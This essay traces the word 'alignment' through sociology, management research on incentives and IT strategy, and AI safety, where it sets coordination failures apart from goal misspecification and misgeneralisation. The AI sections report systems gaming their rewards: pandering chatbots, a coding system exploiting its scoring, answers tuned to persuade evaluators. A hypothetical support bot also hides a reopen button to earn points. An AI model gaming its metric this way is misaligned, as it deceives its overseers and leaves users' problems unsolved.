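# The word "alignment" in management, software engineering and AI safety

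## Two meanings of "alignment" and two kinds of failure

"Alignment" means the arrangement of things in a line and, by extension, the agreement of people, plans or machines with one another or with a standard. It is a technical term in three fields. Management scholars use it for organisations whose plans support each other, especially their business plans and information technology plans. Software engineers use it for the match between what a system has to do and what its testers check. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who adopted the word in the 2010s, use it for AI systems that do what people intend or value. These uses overlap enough that a reader can switch between them without noticing. That becomes a problem when something goes wrong, because a quarrel between two departments needs a different solution from a badly written goal for a machine.

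### The word before AI

The oldest English sense is physical. Merriam-Webster's *Alignment* dates the first known use to 1742, for the proper positioning of parts in relation to each other, and also lists the line that things form and the ground plan of a railway. The word came to apply to people through military use. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Alignment* (1913) includes "an imaginary line to regulate the formation of troops". Political use followed. An online etymology, quword's *align*, dates "to fall into line" to 1853 and the sense of nations taking sides to 1934, though it is weak evidence for exact years.

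Soldiers in a rank can be aligned in two senses. They can be level with one another, and they can stand on the line the officer has in mind. If they all stand on the officer's line, they are also level with one another, but a straight rank can still be ten paces from where the officer wanted it. Merriam-Webster's modern examples illustrate the two senses separately. New alignments within a political party are groups lining up with other groups, while a school that brings its programmes into alignment with state requirements is matching its conduct to a rule.

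The sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt made the distinction explicit in "Aligning actions" (1976). They worked in symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology that studies how people make sense of one another in everyday encounters. They studied the excuses, disclaimers, apologies and explanations of motive that people offer when a situation turns awkward. They called this talk aligning action, and wrote that alignment had a "double meaning" in their analysis. It meant people fitting their individual acts together to produce a joint one. It also meant the fit between what someone does and what the culture considers normal, expected or desirable, and they cared more about this second meaning. When a late dinner guest apologises, for example, the apology gets the dinner moving again and acknowledges that punctuality is still the rule.

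*Resisting Alignment* (2015), a chapter surveying the research on accounts and aligning actions, objects that most of that research assumes an underlying order which people's explanations restore. People often resist efforts to align them, and such efforts can themselves be a means of conflict. It therefore matters who sets the standard, since the guest may refuse to apologise, or the host may demand an apology in order to humiliate the guest.

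The linguist Mark Liberman connected this literature to AI in July 2025. After receiving a call for papers on AI alignment, he had written a Language Log post, *Alignment*, about the word's general spread. A reader replied that the AI usage came from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky or someone in his circle, and Liberman agreed. In a second post, *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, he quoted Stokes and Hewitt at length and judged that their sense of conduct fitting a cultural standard is exactly what AI researchers now mean, "or so it seems to me". He found no sign that Yudkowsky had cited the sociologists, and presumed that Yudkowsky had simply picked up a word in general intellectual use.

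So the two uses are parallel, but one did not come from the other, and "exactly" slightly overstates the similarity. In Stokes and Hewitt's account, people align their own conduct with a shared culture, mostly by talking. In AI, the standard may be one developer's intention, and engineers do most of the aligning by training the system. Both uses involve conduct, a standard, and a gap between them.

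Liberman also suspected an influence from the fantasy role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, in which a character's "alignment" is its moral outlook. The original 1974 rules had three alignments: lawful, neutral and chaotic. The game added a second scale, from good to evil, in 1976. According to one of his readers, the term came from an earlier battle game, Chainmail, where it meant only the side a creature would fight for. If the reader is right, the gaming term also changed from describing which side someone takes to describing their values. Liberman offered no evidence that AI researchers got the term from the game, and he could not see how the game's usage connected with the sociologists'.

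He did offer some numbers, from a quick search of research literature by five-year period. A selection:

| Years | Hits for "alignment" | Hits for "results" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 19,000 | 200,000 | 10.53 |
| 1980–1984 | 56,900 | 355,000 | 6.24 |
| 1990–1994 | 207,000 | 362,000 | 1.75 |
| 2000–2004 | 644,000 | 799,000 | 1.24 |
| 2010–2014 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 0.62 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 1.05 |
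| 2020–2024 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 1.86 |

The ratio is the number of hits for "results" divided by the number for "alignment". Liberman included "results" as a rough gauge of how much literature the search covered, so a falling ratio means that "alignment" was becoming more common relative to that literature. Taken at face value, the ratios mean that the word's relative frequency peaked in 2010–2014 and has declined ever since, during the years in which AI researchers adopted it.

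These search counts are weak evidence. They combine every sense of "alignment", so a paper on aligning DNA sequences counts the same as a paper on aligning chatbots. The numbers also look odd. Nearly every empirical paper contains the word "results", yet in 2010–2014 "alignment" supposedly returned 1.6 times as many hits as "results" did. Hits for "results" also fell from 856,000 in 2005–2009 to 760,000 in the next five years, though research publishing is unlikely to have shrunk by a tenth. The counts are good enough to show that "alignment" became much more common between the 1970s and the 2000s, but not who caused the increase.

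Only some dictionaries include the AI sense of *alignment*. Wiktionary has an entry for the goals and values of an AI, beside "an alliance of factions", but Merriam-Webster still had no AI sense in November 2026. Specialists use both of the older ideas in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence for governments. Its glossary defines alignment as an AI system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms. A few pages later, it defines miscoordination, which happens when actors who share a goal cannot "align their behaviours" to reach it.

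### When people fail to coordinate

A coordination failure is a bad outcome that can have any of three distinct causes: people or organisations lack shared information, they compete, or they disagree about goals. It can happen even if every tool does as it is told.

Suppose a company's sales department and its warehouse must each pick a standard for recording orders, A or B, and software for one standard cannot read the other. If both pick A, each department saves 10 hours of work a week. If both pick B, each saves 8. If they pick differently, neither saves anything. The departments want the same outcome but lack information about each other's choice. If each tosses a coin, they match on A a quarter of the time and on B a quarter of the time, so each can expect to save only 10/4 + 8/4 = 4.5 hours. If sales emails the warehouse to say it is choosing A, each saves 10, because the warehouse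 then saves 10 hours by choosing A and nothing by choosing B. Organisations can get stuck for a similar reason. If both departments already use B, whichever moves to A alone goes from saving 8 hours to saving none, so both stay with B until they arrange to move together.

Suppose both departments have settled on A, and A turns out to need tedious data entry. A department that does the entry properly spends 6 hours a week on it, and its clean records save each of the two departments 4 hours. If both do it, each gains 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 hours. If sales quietly stops while the warehouse continues, sales gains 4 hours and the warehouse loses 2. If both stop, neither gains anything. Whatever the other department does, each is 2 hours better off if it stops. So both stop, and each ends up 2 hours worse off than if both had continued.

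Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An email does not solve it, because each department already knows all the numbers and little stops either from breaking a promise to carry on. The cause here is rivalry, in the broad sense that each side can gain at the other's expense, and the solution is to change the payoffs. Suppose the company docks the equivalent of 3 hours from any department that skips the entry. Carrying on is then the better choice whatever the other department does: it yields 2 hours rather than 1 if the other carries on, and −2 rather than −3 if the other skips.

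Disagreement about goals is a different problem. Suppose standard A is faster and standard B is more careful. Sales mainly wants orders to go out fast, and the warehouse mainly wants them to go out without mistakes. Even if both departments have studied the same figures and neither is after a bigger budget, sales will prefer A and the warehouse will prefer B. More information might even make the disagreement worse. They need a way to settle it, such as a vote, a bargain or a manager's ruling, and somebody will probably dislike the result.

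Research on groups of AI systems makes a similar distinction but divides the cases differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "miscoordination" only for agents that fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, and "conflict" for agents that fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Missing information can cause either one. The definition of "same goal" is strict. Two contestants who both want the prize do not share a goal in this sense, because each wants a different person to win it. Teammates who win or lose together do share one. According to the survey, few human cases are that clear-cut, since even teammates care who scores the winning point.

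*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, argues that common standards and reliable communication can fix miscoordination, whereas conflict follows directly from the agents' incentives, which better communication doesn't change. According to the multi-agent survey, miscoordination should ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but conflict may get worse. It seems plausible that cleverer staff in the two departments would likewise agree on A sooner, but also notice sooner that they could skip the data entry.

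The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when their interests or information differ from yours. You are the principal and they are the agent. For example, a homeowner pays a builder by the day for a job that the builder knows takes ten days. The homeowner does not know this, so the builder can stretch the job to fifteen days and earn half as much again. The builder understands the instruction, so between people this is a coordination failure that combines missing information with diverging interests. Writers on AI have borrowed these terms, and in the multi-agent survey, "principal" means whoever an AI agent acts for. The terms need some care when applied to AI, because the builder wanted money before being hired, but an AI system may have no aims except those its training produced.

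### When the AI system has the wrong goal

A value-specification failure is a bad outcome that happens because someone gave an AI system a goal that differs from what they wanted. AI researchers often call this goal misspecification.

For example, the owner of a small firm might set up an AI system to answer customer support requests, or "tickets". The owner wants customers' problems solved, but solved problems are hard to count, so the owner has the system trained to earn one point for every ticket it closes. The system could earn the point by working through the problem or by sending a stock reply and closing the ticket. If the owner notices the stock replies and changes the rule so that a ticket earns a point only if the customer does not reopen it, the system could still earn points without solving problems by making tickets difficult to reopen.

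| Way of working | Closed | Solved | Reopened | Points for closing | Points for closing without reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work through each problem | 60 | 54 | 4 | 60 | 56 |
| Send a stock reply and close | 100 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Send a stock reply and hide the "reopen" button | 100 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 90 |

Under the original rule, the stock reply scores 100 points and honest work scores 60, so the owner gets 20 solved problems a day instead of a possible 54. The new rule puts honest work ahead of the stock reply, 56 to 50, even though it still credits the system for 30 customers who gave up. But hiding the button scores 90, and a system that searches widely enough for points will find that option. A rough measure can be good enough as long as the best way to score well is also the best way to do the job, and under the new rule it isn't.

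This story involves no disagreement between people, because there is only one owner, who knows what they want. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, makes the general point that even when one person's preferences are well defined and fixed, a subtle error in the specification can produce unacceptable results. It treats disagreement between people as a separate problem, which it calls "fundamentally unsolvable", though societies have procedures such as voting that people accept as a way to live with it.

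Real systems behave like the support system. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. The Singapore survey also describes chatbots that learned to pander to users' opinions because their training rewarded approval, and a coding system that wrote "let's hack" before exploiting the way its work was scored.

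LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, point out that when AI was rule-based, developers would have called unintended behavior a bug, meaning a defect in the logic or the specification. They distrust the newer term "alignment" because it suggests moral harmony between people and machines, while researchers measure something much narrower. They have a point about the support system, since its owner wrote a bad rule and "bug" describes that well enough.

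The older word fits less well when nobody wrote a bad rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed with several examples that an AI system can learn a different goal from the one its designers trained it on, even though they stated that goal correctly. This third kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard illustration is a video game in which a system had to collect a coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the system received its reward if and only if it got the coin, so the specification had no gap. During training, though, the coin always sat at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the system ran past it and competently reached the end of the level, which was the goal it had learned.

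The support system could fail this way too. Suppose the owner checks every ticket by hand and awards a point only when the problem is actually solved. But all the training tickets are about forgotten passwords, so the system learns to send a password-reset link. After launch, 40 of every 100 tickets are about billing, and those 40 customers also get a reset link. Changing the reward wouldn't help, because the reward was already correct and the training lacked billing questions.

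### Telling the failures apart

We can sort most cases by asking whether the harm would remain if all the people involved agreed and shared what they knew, and whether it would remain if the AI system did exactly what the person instructing it meant.

| Harm remains if the people agree and share? | Harm remains if the AI does what its instructor meant? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Coordination failure |
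| Yes | No | Value-specification failure or goal misgeneralisation |
| No | No | Both kinds had a part, and repairing either would have prevented the harm |
| Yes | Yes | Each was enough to cause the harm alone, or the cause lies elsewhere |

If the fault lies in the AI system, the next question is whether a system that pursued the stated goal perfectly would still do damage. If so, the specification was wrong. If not, the system learned something other than the stated goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that both can happen at once, when a developer states a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises it badly.

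In this question, "agreed" means that people agree on a plan and keep to it. In the data-entry example, both departments would happily agree that 2 hours each is better than none, and both would still skip the work.

"Meant" is harder to pin down. The multi-agent survey reports a test in which two advanced AI models, trained on the driving conventions of two different countries, could fail to coordinate when they met. On a narrow reading, each model did what its instructor meant because it drove as it was trained to, and the failure was one of coordination between the people responsible, who had not agreed on a side of the road. On a broad reading, every instructor also meant "and don't crash", so the models did not do what their instructors meant. But then almost any disaster involving an AI system is a failure to do what somebody meant, and the question no longer separates the two kinds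 of failure. The question is more useful if "meant" covers only what the instructor had in mind for their own system, given what they knew at the time.

Many important cases will fall in the third row. Suppose the support system is used in a larger company, where the finance department wants cheap support and the service department wants satisfied customers. They cannot agree on what the system should aim for, so they settle on tickets closed, the one number both already track. The service department's records show that half the customers who get a stock reply write back, but nobody tells the engineers who set the reward. The system then does what it did for the small firm. The departments would have chosen a better measure if they had shared what they knew and settled their disagreement. The customers would also have been fine if the system had somehow aimed to solve their problems despite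 its reward. The case is therefore both a specification failure and a coordination failure, and someone who hears only one of these descriptions will look for only one of the two repairs.

The case also suggests asking first whether the instructor meant something definite. The small firm's owner did, so one can ask whether the system did it, but finance and service had no single shared intention until they settled their disagreement. Even a single person may be less definite than the owner. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists preferences that are malleable, incomplete or made up along the way among the unsolved problems of specification. When the instructor is a committee, a company or a public, the question of whether the AI did what they meant may have no answer until the people have aligned with one another to some extent.

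## Management, 1970s to 2015: fitting plans, people and incentives together

Companies struggled to agree on goals and get people to pursue them long before they used AI systems. Since the 1970s, some management scholars have studied incentives, including why people acting for others so often don't do what those others want, and what it costs to prevent this. Others have studied how a company's plans for information technology (IT) and its business strategy can support each other. Only the scholars of planning adopted "alignment" as their term, but those who study incentives have more to say about badly written goals.

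### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling analysed the principal-agent problem between a company's managers and the outsiders who finance it. Assuming that everyone looks after their own interests, they explained why a manager who owns part of a company will run it differently from one who owns all of it.

Suppose a manager is considering a $100,000 refit of her office. The refit is worth $60,000 to her and nothing to the business. If she owns the whole company, she bears the full cost and decides against it. If she has sold 60% of the shares to outsiders, her share of the cost is $40,000, so the refit makes her $20,000 better off and the outsiders $60,000 worse off.

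The outsiders can try to prevent this, but that costs money too. On page 308, Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"), and the "residual loss" the principal still suffers because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones for the principal. Say the outsiders pay an auditor $10,000, the manager spends $5,000 of her own money on extra reports to reassure them, and under this scrutiny she cuts the refit to $20,000. The outsiders' share of the smaller refit is $12,000, so agency costs come to 10,000 + 5,000 + 12,000 = $27,000, compared with $60,000 if nobody had checked. A second auditor might stop the refit altogether, but if that auditor charges $30,000, the outsiders would spend more than the $12,000 they would save.

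Perfect agreement between agent and principal usually costs more than it is worth, and Jensen and Meckling concluded that a manager's failure to maximise a company's value is not necessarily inefficient. They thought the same problem arose in universities, unions and government bureaus, and even between two people writing a paper together.

They also warned, on page 311, against treating a firm as a person with motivations and intentions. In their view, a firm is a legal fiction at the centre of many contracts, and its "behaviour", like the price of wheat, results from a process that balances the conflicting aims of individuals. If they were right, the question "what does the company want?" may have no answer beyond what particular people in it want, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to align something with "the business".

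Jensen and Meckling assumed that people set up their contracts sensibly, given the costs, but Steven Kerr collected cases in which they had not. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates his 1975 article and keeps its argument that organisations often reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage.

The most detailed case, on page 11, is the health claims division of an American insurance company. The company wanted accurate payments, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. These counts mainly caught underpayments, because customers who received too much mostly kept quiet. Staff also had to pay a certain percentage of claims within two days, so they had little time to ask a doctor which of two operations a patient had undergone. New employees soon learned the informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

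The company's pay rises made matters worse. An outstanding worker got 5%, an above-average worker 4%, and a grossly negligent one 3%. On a salary of $20,000, each step was worth $200 a year. But a worker who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise, which for most people meant $800. The company hoped for good performance but mainly got attendance, and didn't get even that reliably, because it counted absences and ignored their length. A worker already on a second absence could avoid a third by staying at home until the first was more than six months old.

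The complaint count has the same flaw as the support system that earned a point for every closed ticket, but the claims clerks knew that the company wanted accurate payments. They also cared about their own pay and spare time, so the case is a principal-agent problem as well as a badly chosen measure. This also gives a manager a remedy besides a better formula. Kerr acknowledged that some employees do a job well because they care about it, whatever the system rewards, although the employer is then only "a fortunate bystander".

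Some of Kerr's other cases are less convincing. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 if they judged an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 if they did not. Of the 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 (about 95%) ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees are indefensible, but the percentage alone does not show that they changed any findings. Families and officials presumably start such proceedings mostly when they already seriously doubt someone's capacity, so one would need to know the rate under a flat fee.

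Kerr's comparison of two wars overlooks how little one soldier's obedience affected the outcome. An American soldier in the Second World War went home when the war was won, Kerr wrote, so obeying orders served the soldier's own wish to go home. In Vietnam, a soldier went home at the end of a fixed tour whether or not anyone was winning, and so had less reason to obey. But in the Second World War, one soldier's obedience hardly changed the date the war ended and could easily get that soldier killed. Someone who cared only about getting home would have hung back in 1944 too, and let the others win the war. Two departments that each gain by skipping their share of the data entry face the same problem. A reward can match the commander's goal exactly and still fail to motivate individuals if it depends on what everybody does. Kerr also observed that mutineers in Vietnam were more likely to get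 rest than punishment, which explains disobedience there better because that incentive applied to each soldier separately.

Kerr gave four general causes for such follies: fascination with "objective" numbers, overemphasis on behaviour that is easy to see, hypocrisy, and a preference for fairness over efficiency. Only the first two describe mistakes in turning a goal into a reward. A hypocrite privately wants the behaviour that the reward produces, and so has specified the reward correctly but lied about the goal. Someone who puts fairness first may have knowingly accepted a loss of efficiency. An outsider who sees only the stated goal and the reward cannot tell these cases apart.

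*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) took that line of thought further, arguing that modern organisations, including those Kerr called fouled up, often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that an inconsistent reward system can be a sophisticated way to do it. One of its examples is a police department, whose working goals may require activities such as social work. It seems plausible that a department that paid officers for arrests and only hoped for patience with drunks would get some of both, while a single formula would sacrifice one to the other. So a mismatch between the reward and the stated hope is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

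Kerr's article does not use the word "alignment", but *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter on performance measurement, takes the article's lesson to be that organisations should "align" their reward systems with the behaviour they want. The chapter criticises accounting researchers for having reduced the reward system to bonus plans, and for treating measuring and paying for a behaviour as enough to obtain it.

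### A model for fitting IT to the business

In research on information systems (IS), "alignment" at first meant only that the computing department sat in the right place in the company's structure. *A Meta-model of Alignment* (Leonard and Seddon, 2012), a review of forty years of this literature, traces an early use to surveys in which the Society for Information Management asked computing managers about their most pressing issues. The 1984 survey defined the alignment issue as "aligning the IS organization with that of the enterprise", and later surveys kept that definition until 1996.

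Other scholars were already working on plans. In 1978 William King argued that companies should base their planning for information systems closely on their overall strategic planning. The two subjects came together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose Management in the 1990s programme studied how computers were affecting companies. Henderson and Venkatraman's working paper for the programme, *Strategic alignment* (1989), described a process for integrating IT strategy with business strategy. Their fuller working paper, *Strategic Alignment* (1990), written with funding from IBM, presented the Strategic Alignment Model. Their 1993 article on the model in the *IBM Systems Journal* became the version that most people cite.

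Companies had first used computers for accounts and payroll, and later to run their operations. In both roles IT served a strategy that somebody else had chosen. Henderson and Venkatraman thought IT had now acquired a third role, in which a new technical capability could change what a company sold and how it competed. A model in which IT only takes orders would miss this, so they gave IT a strategy of its own and ended up with four domains of choice:

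| | Business | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| External (position in a market) | Business strategy: which products and markets, what the company does better than rivals, which alliances it makes | IT strategy: which technologies to draw on, what the systems must be especially good at, whether to build, buy or share them |
| Internal (how the work gets done) | Organisational infrastructure and processes: structure, workflows, skills | IT infrastructure and processes: architecture, work processes, skills |

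The model has two dimensions. Strategic fit, shown vertically in the table, relates a company's external position to its internal arrangements. Functional integration, shown horizontally, relates the business side to the IT side.

The top right box, IT strategy, was the unfamiliar one. Henderson and Venkatraman explained it with the example of Eastman Kodak, which had handed its data centres over to IBM. That decision belongs to IT strategy because it was about what to buy in the market for technology. Whether Kodak's own programmers should work centrally or in separate business units was a choice about internal IT processes.

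They then distinguished three ways the domains can relate. The simplest, which they called "bivariate fit", is a match between two neighbouring domains, such as business strategy and company structure. A company could check every pair separately and still have problems, because what suits one pair may conflict with what suits another.

Cross-domain alignment links three boxes in sequence. A planner can start from any of the four boxes and go round the table in either direction, which gives eight possible sequences. Henderson and Venkatraman concentrated on the four that start from a strategy:

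| Perspective | Sequence | Domain it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy implementation | Business strategy, then organisation, then IT infrastructure | IT strategy |
| Technology exploitation | IT strategy, then business strategy, then organisation | IT infrastructure |
| Technology leverage | Business strategy, then IT strategy, then IT infrastructure | Organisation |
| Technology implementation | IT strategy, then IT infrastructure, then organisation | Business strategy |

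Their example of technology leverage is American Express (pages 17–18). The company wanted to distinguish its charge card by approving purchases quickly and sending cardholders copies of their receipts. But the card had no preset spending limit, so approval normally took longer than for a rival's credit card with a fixed limit, and customers might switch to the faster card. Copying and posting paper slips was also becoming too expensive. These are matters of business strategy, the first box in the sequence.

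The next box is IT strategy. American Express needed expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, to help approve purchases, and optical scanning, storage and laser printing to reproduce the slips. The last box is IT infrastructure. The company had to change how its IT staff developed, maintained and controlled these systems. If it had considered only the first two boxes, it might have chosen an excellent expert system that nobody in the company could maintain.

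The sequence leaves out the fourth domain, which includes whether the people who used to approve purchases needed new jobs, new training or new managers. By Henderson and Venkatraman's standard, American Express is therefore an example of cross-domain alignment but not of full strategic alignment, which requires attention to all four domains in a continuing loop. Strategic alignment has a weaker form, in which planners go round the loop in one direction, and a stronger form, in which they consider both directions and so also question the domain they started from.

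A planning process can easily cover all four domains and still miss a link between two of them. The company described on page 23 had a process that covered all four, but its managers considered it ineffective. The company had gone through technology exploitation and then strategy implementation. The table of sequences shows that this examined the link between business strategy and organisation twice and never examined the link between IT strategy and IT infrastructure. Nobody had checked whether the IT department could build what the IT strategy called for, and trouble in moving from one generation of systems to the next contributed heavily to the failure. In the terms used for coordination failures, people lacked shared information, which a more thorough planning process could have supplied.

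The model is a tidy guide to what planners might forget, but it was less clear whether considering everything in it makes a company perform better. Henderson and Venkatraman predicted that it would, other things being equal. However, on pages 24–26 they said they had not yet tested this, and they warned against prescribing on the basis of isolated cases. They also knew of several organisations that had already made the model central to their planning.

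### Putting a number on fit

To test the prediction, researchers had to measure alignment, and they measured very different things. In *Measuring the Linkage Between Business and Information Technology Objectives* (*MIS Quarterly*, 1996), Reich and Benbasat called it "linkage" and defined it as the degree to which a company's mission, objectives and plans for IT support those of the business and are supported by them. Linkage had an intellectual dimension, the content of the plans, and a social dimension, whether business and IT executives understand each other's objectives and plans. A company can have one without the other. For example, a consultant might write matching plans that neither group of executives has read, or the executives might talk often and agree on everything but write none of it down.

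Reich and Benbasat studied ten business units in three large Canadian life insurance companies to find measures of the social dimension. They read strategic plans and committee minutes and interviewed business and IT executives. They judged that the most promising short-term measure was how well executives understood each other's current objectives, and the most promising long-term measure was whether they shared a vision of what IT would be for. Asking executives to rate the linkage could substitute for the short-term measure "with some precautions". Ten business units could show which measures were workable, but hardly which ones predicted profits.

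Much of the literature did compare alignment with performance, and researchers doing so also had to choose how to calculate alignment. Suppose a researcher scores companies from 1 to 7 on how strongly they pursue low costs, and again on how well their IT supports low costs. One method, called matching, takes the gap between the scores and counts a small gap as good alignment. Another, called moderation, multiplies the scores, on the theory that IT support should matter more when a company pursues low costs more strongly.

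| Company | Business emphasis on low costs | IT support for low costs | Gap | Product | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 4% |
| Third | 7 | 5 | 2 | 35 | 7% |

The third company grows fastest, but it is the worst aligned when measured by the gap and the best aligned when measured by the product, so alignment looks harmful on the first measure and beneficial on the second. The product is also misleading here, because each company's growth rate equals its business score, so one could predict growth perfectly while ignoring IT. A researcher would therefore use far more than three companies and fit an equation such as growth = *a* + *b* × business + *c* × IT + *d* × (business × IT). Because this equation allows for the two separate scores, a positive *d* would mean that IT support adds more growth in companies that care more about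 costs.

A third approach compares each company's whole pattern of scores with an ideal pattern, which avoids picking one pair of scores. But if the researcher derives the ideal from the most successful companies in the sample, closeness to it will correlate with success partly because of how the ideal was chosen.

Unsurprisingly, the results varied. Leonard and Seddon list a 1997 study by Yolande Chan and colleagues among those that demonstrated strategic benefits. It compared business and IT strategies using typologies of strategy. They also cite a 2000 study in which Jonathan Palmer and Lynne Markus found no benefits from alignment among specialty retailers with "quick response" systems, which help shops restock what is selling. The two studies covered different kinds of company and measured fit differently, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. In 2006, Chan and other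 colleagues reported that the importance of alignment depended on a company's industry and strategy, which suggests that differences in measurement don't fully explain the varied results.

The number of definitions kept growing. By 2007, an annotated bibliography by Chan and Blaize Horner Reich covered 150 papers. Leonard and Seddon complained that it was increasingly hard to see how the studies fitted together. In the computing managers' surveys, the meaning of alignment had also changed, from the position of the computing department to IT being in harmony with the strategies, goals and needs of the business. Alignment stayed near the top of managers' lists of concerns throughout, but this is weaker evidence of a lasting problem than it seems, because managers in 1984 and 2006 were ranking different things under the same name.

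### The alignment trap

In 2007 four authors from the consulting firm Bain argued that alignment could make companies worse off. Bain's *Avoiding the alignment trap in IT* (2007) defined alignment as the degree to which the IT group understands the priorities of the business and acts consistently with them. It distinguished this from effectiveness, meaning that systems run reliably without excess complexity and that projects arrive on time, on budget and with the promised functions. The authors surveyed more than 500 senior business and technology executives worldwide and interviewed 30 chief information officers and other leaders. They sorted the companies into four groups, with spending and three-year revenue growth relative to the average of the survey:

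| Group | Share of respondents | IT spending | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither highly aligned nor highly effective ("maintenance zone") | Almost 75% | Average | 2% below |
| Highly aligned only ("alignment trap") | 11% | 13% above | 14% below |
| Highly effective only | About 8% | 15% below | 11% above |
| Both | 7% | 6% below | 35% above |

The percentages are relative. If average growth was 10% a year, 35% above average means 13.5%, not 45%.

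High alignment went with higher spending and slower growth among companies with ineffective IT, but with much faster growth among companies with effective IT. A survey that measured only alignment would have missed this difference. Weighted by size, the two highly aligned groups together had growth of (11 × −14 + 7 × 35) / 18, or about 5% above average, while the rest were about 1% below. A researcher with only those two figures would have recommended more alignment to every company, including those in the trap.

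Bain's explanation begins with the discount broker Charles Schwab, where each division had pursued its own IT projects in response to its own competitors, and the IT department had tried to satisfy them all. This left Schwab with overlapping systems that were slow and expensive to change. It was spending 18% of its revenue on IT, while three leading competitors spent 13% or less. At the mining company De Beers, IT staff worked closely with each mine's managers and wrote whatever programs they asked for, often in whichever computer language the programmer knew, so a program from one mine might not work at another. At the bank National City, IT staff belonged to particular business units, and nobody would pay for a large repair to the shared core systems.

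These IT departments were doing what someone in the business wanted, but the divisions wanted different things, and each had little reason to pay for simplicity that would mostly benefit the others. This was a coordination failure among the divisions, even though each could truthfully call its IT well aligned. Whether the company as a whole was aligned depends on what "the business" means, the question Jensen and Meckling had warned about. Some of the executives in Bain's trap may have been reporting alignment with their own division. If so, part of what Bain measured as too much alignment was a lack of alignment across the company.

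Bain recommended simplifying and standardising before pursuing alignment. De Beers spent three and a half years and about $45 million replacing most of its local programs with a single system, after which financial reports took four days instead of two weeks. The approach is sensible, but the survey does not prove that the order matters, because it compared different companies at one point in time and did not follow companies as they moved between groups.

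The ratings are also a problem. Bain acknowledged that it had combined executives' assessments of their own companies with actual data on spending and performance. An executive whose company is growing fast may be inclined to rate its IT as both aligned and effective, in which case the growth produced the rating. That could help explain the top group, though it explains less well why companies with highly aligned but ineffective IT grew so slowly. The groups are also small, since 7% of a sample of 500 is 35 respondents and 11% is 55. And because Bain advises companies on IT, it has an interest in finding that the usual advice is wrong and that better advice is available. The result gives later studies good reason to measure alignment and effectiveness separately, but it is too weak to justify telling a company to ignore alignment for three years.

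### Whether there was anything to measure

Ten years before Bain's survey, the information-systems scholar Claudio Ciborra had made a deeper objection in *De profundis?* (1997), which begins with a sardonic history of the research programme. At a meeting in a "fancy Californian resort" in early 1994, academics and consultants wondered how to tell whether a firm was aligned and how to measure alignment. In 1995 a manager at IBM's consulting group privately doubted that the research would lead anywhere, and the corporate funding soon stopped. In 1996, researchers who had earlier written about strategic alignment won a best-paper award for a study of how firms link strategy and IT, without using the term.

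Ciborra thought it was "close to a truism" that a company's technology should suit its strategy, but that this was rare in practice (page 68). Researchers who watched managers at work saw them improvising, betting and muddling through, then calling the result a strategy. Technology also "drifted", because employees used it in ways that nobody had planned. For example, staff might fear software designed for sharing knowledge because they saw it as a tool for watching them. Ciborra concluded that there is no pure alignment to measure (page 71). In Ciborra's view, researchers had drawn strategy and technology as two boxes joined by a line, then tried to measure the strength of the line.

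As an alternative, Ciborra described how people make technology work by taking care of it over years, learning to accommodate it like a guest who may turn out to be hostile, and cultivating it. Cultivation can even depend on a bad fit. Toyota invested in flexible production to cope with small markets and short production runs, and those investments later enabled a strategy of competing internationally. A planner insisting on matching Toyota's technology to its needs at the time might have blocked the investments.

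These observations explain persuasively how plans go wrong, but they don't show that fit is imaginary. Henderson and Venkatraman had already compared alignment to shooting at a moving target, so drift alone doesn't refute their model. The evidence also counts against the charge that alignment is a truism. If alignment were good by definition, Palmer and Markus could not have looked for its benefits and found none, and Bain could not have found a group of highly aligned companies that were doing badly.

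Defenders of the concept can cite the studies in which fit did predict performance. These studies counter the claim that there was nothing to measure, but not Ciborra's point that many successful systems grew out of tinkering and only looked aligned afterwards. Suppose ten companies tinker, and the three whose experiments happen to suit their markets prosper. A survey would correctly find that alignment goes with success, but a manager couldn't learn from it how to plan for alignment. To settle the question, researchers would need to record what companies intended before the results came in, and compare companies that planned for alignment with similar ones that did not.

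Ciborra did not want to abandon the concept, and wrote on page 78 that it was probably too early for a funeral. He was right, since the *IBM Systems Journal* reprinted Henderson and Venkatraman's article in 1999 and the literature kept growing. *Aligning Alignment with Strategic Context* (2017), another literature review, called on researchers to move beyond "alignment" because the word implied that business and IT were divided and that IT followed. This is a fair complaint about the way many companies used the word, but it is less fair to the original model, in which two of the four main sequences start from IT strategy and one of those then changes business strategy.

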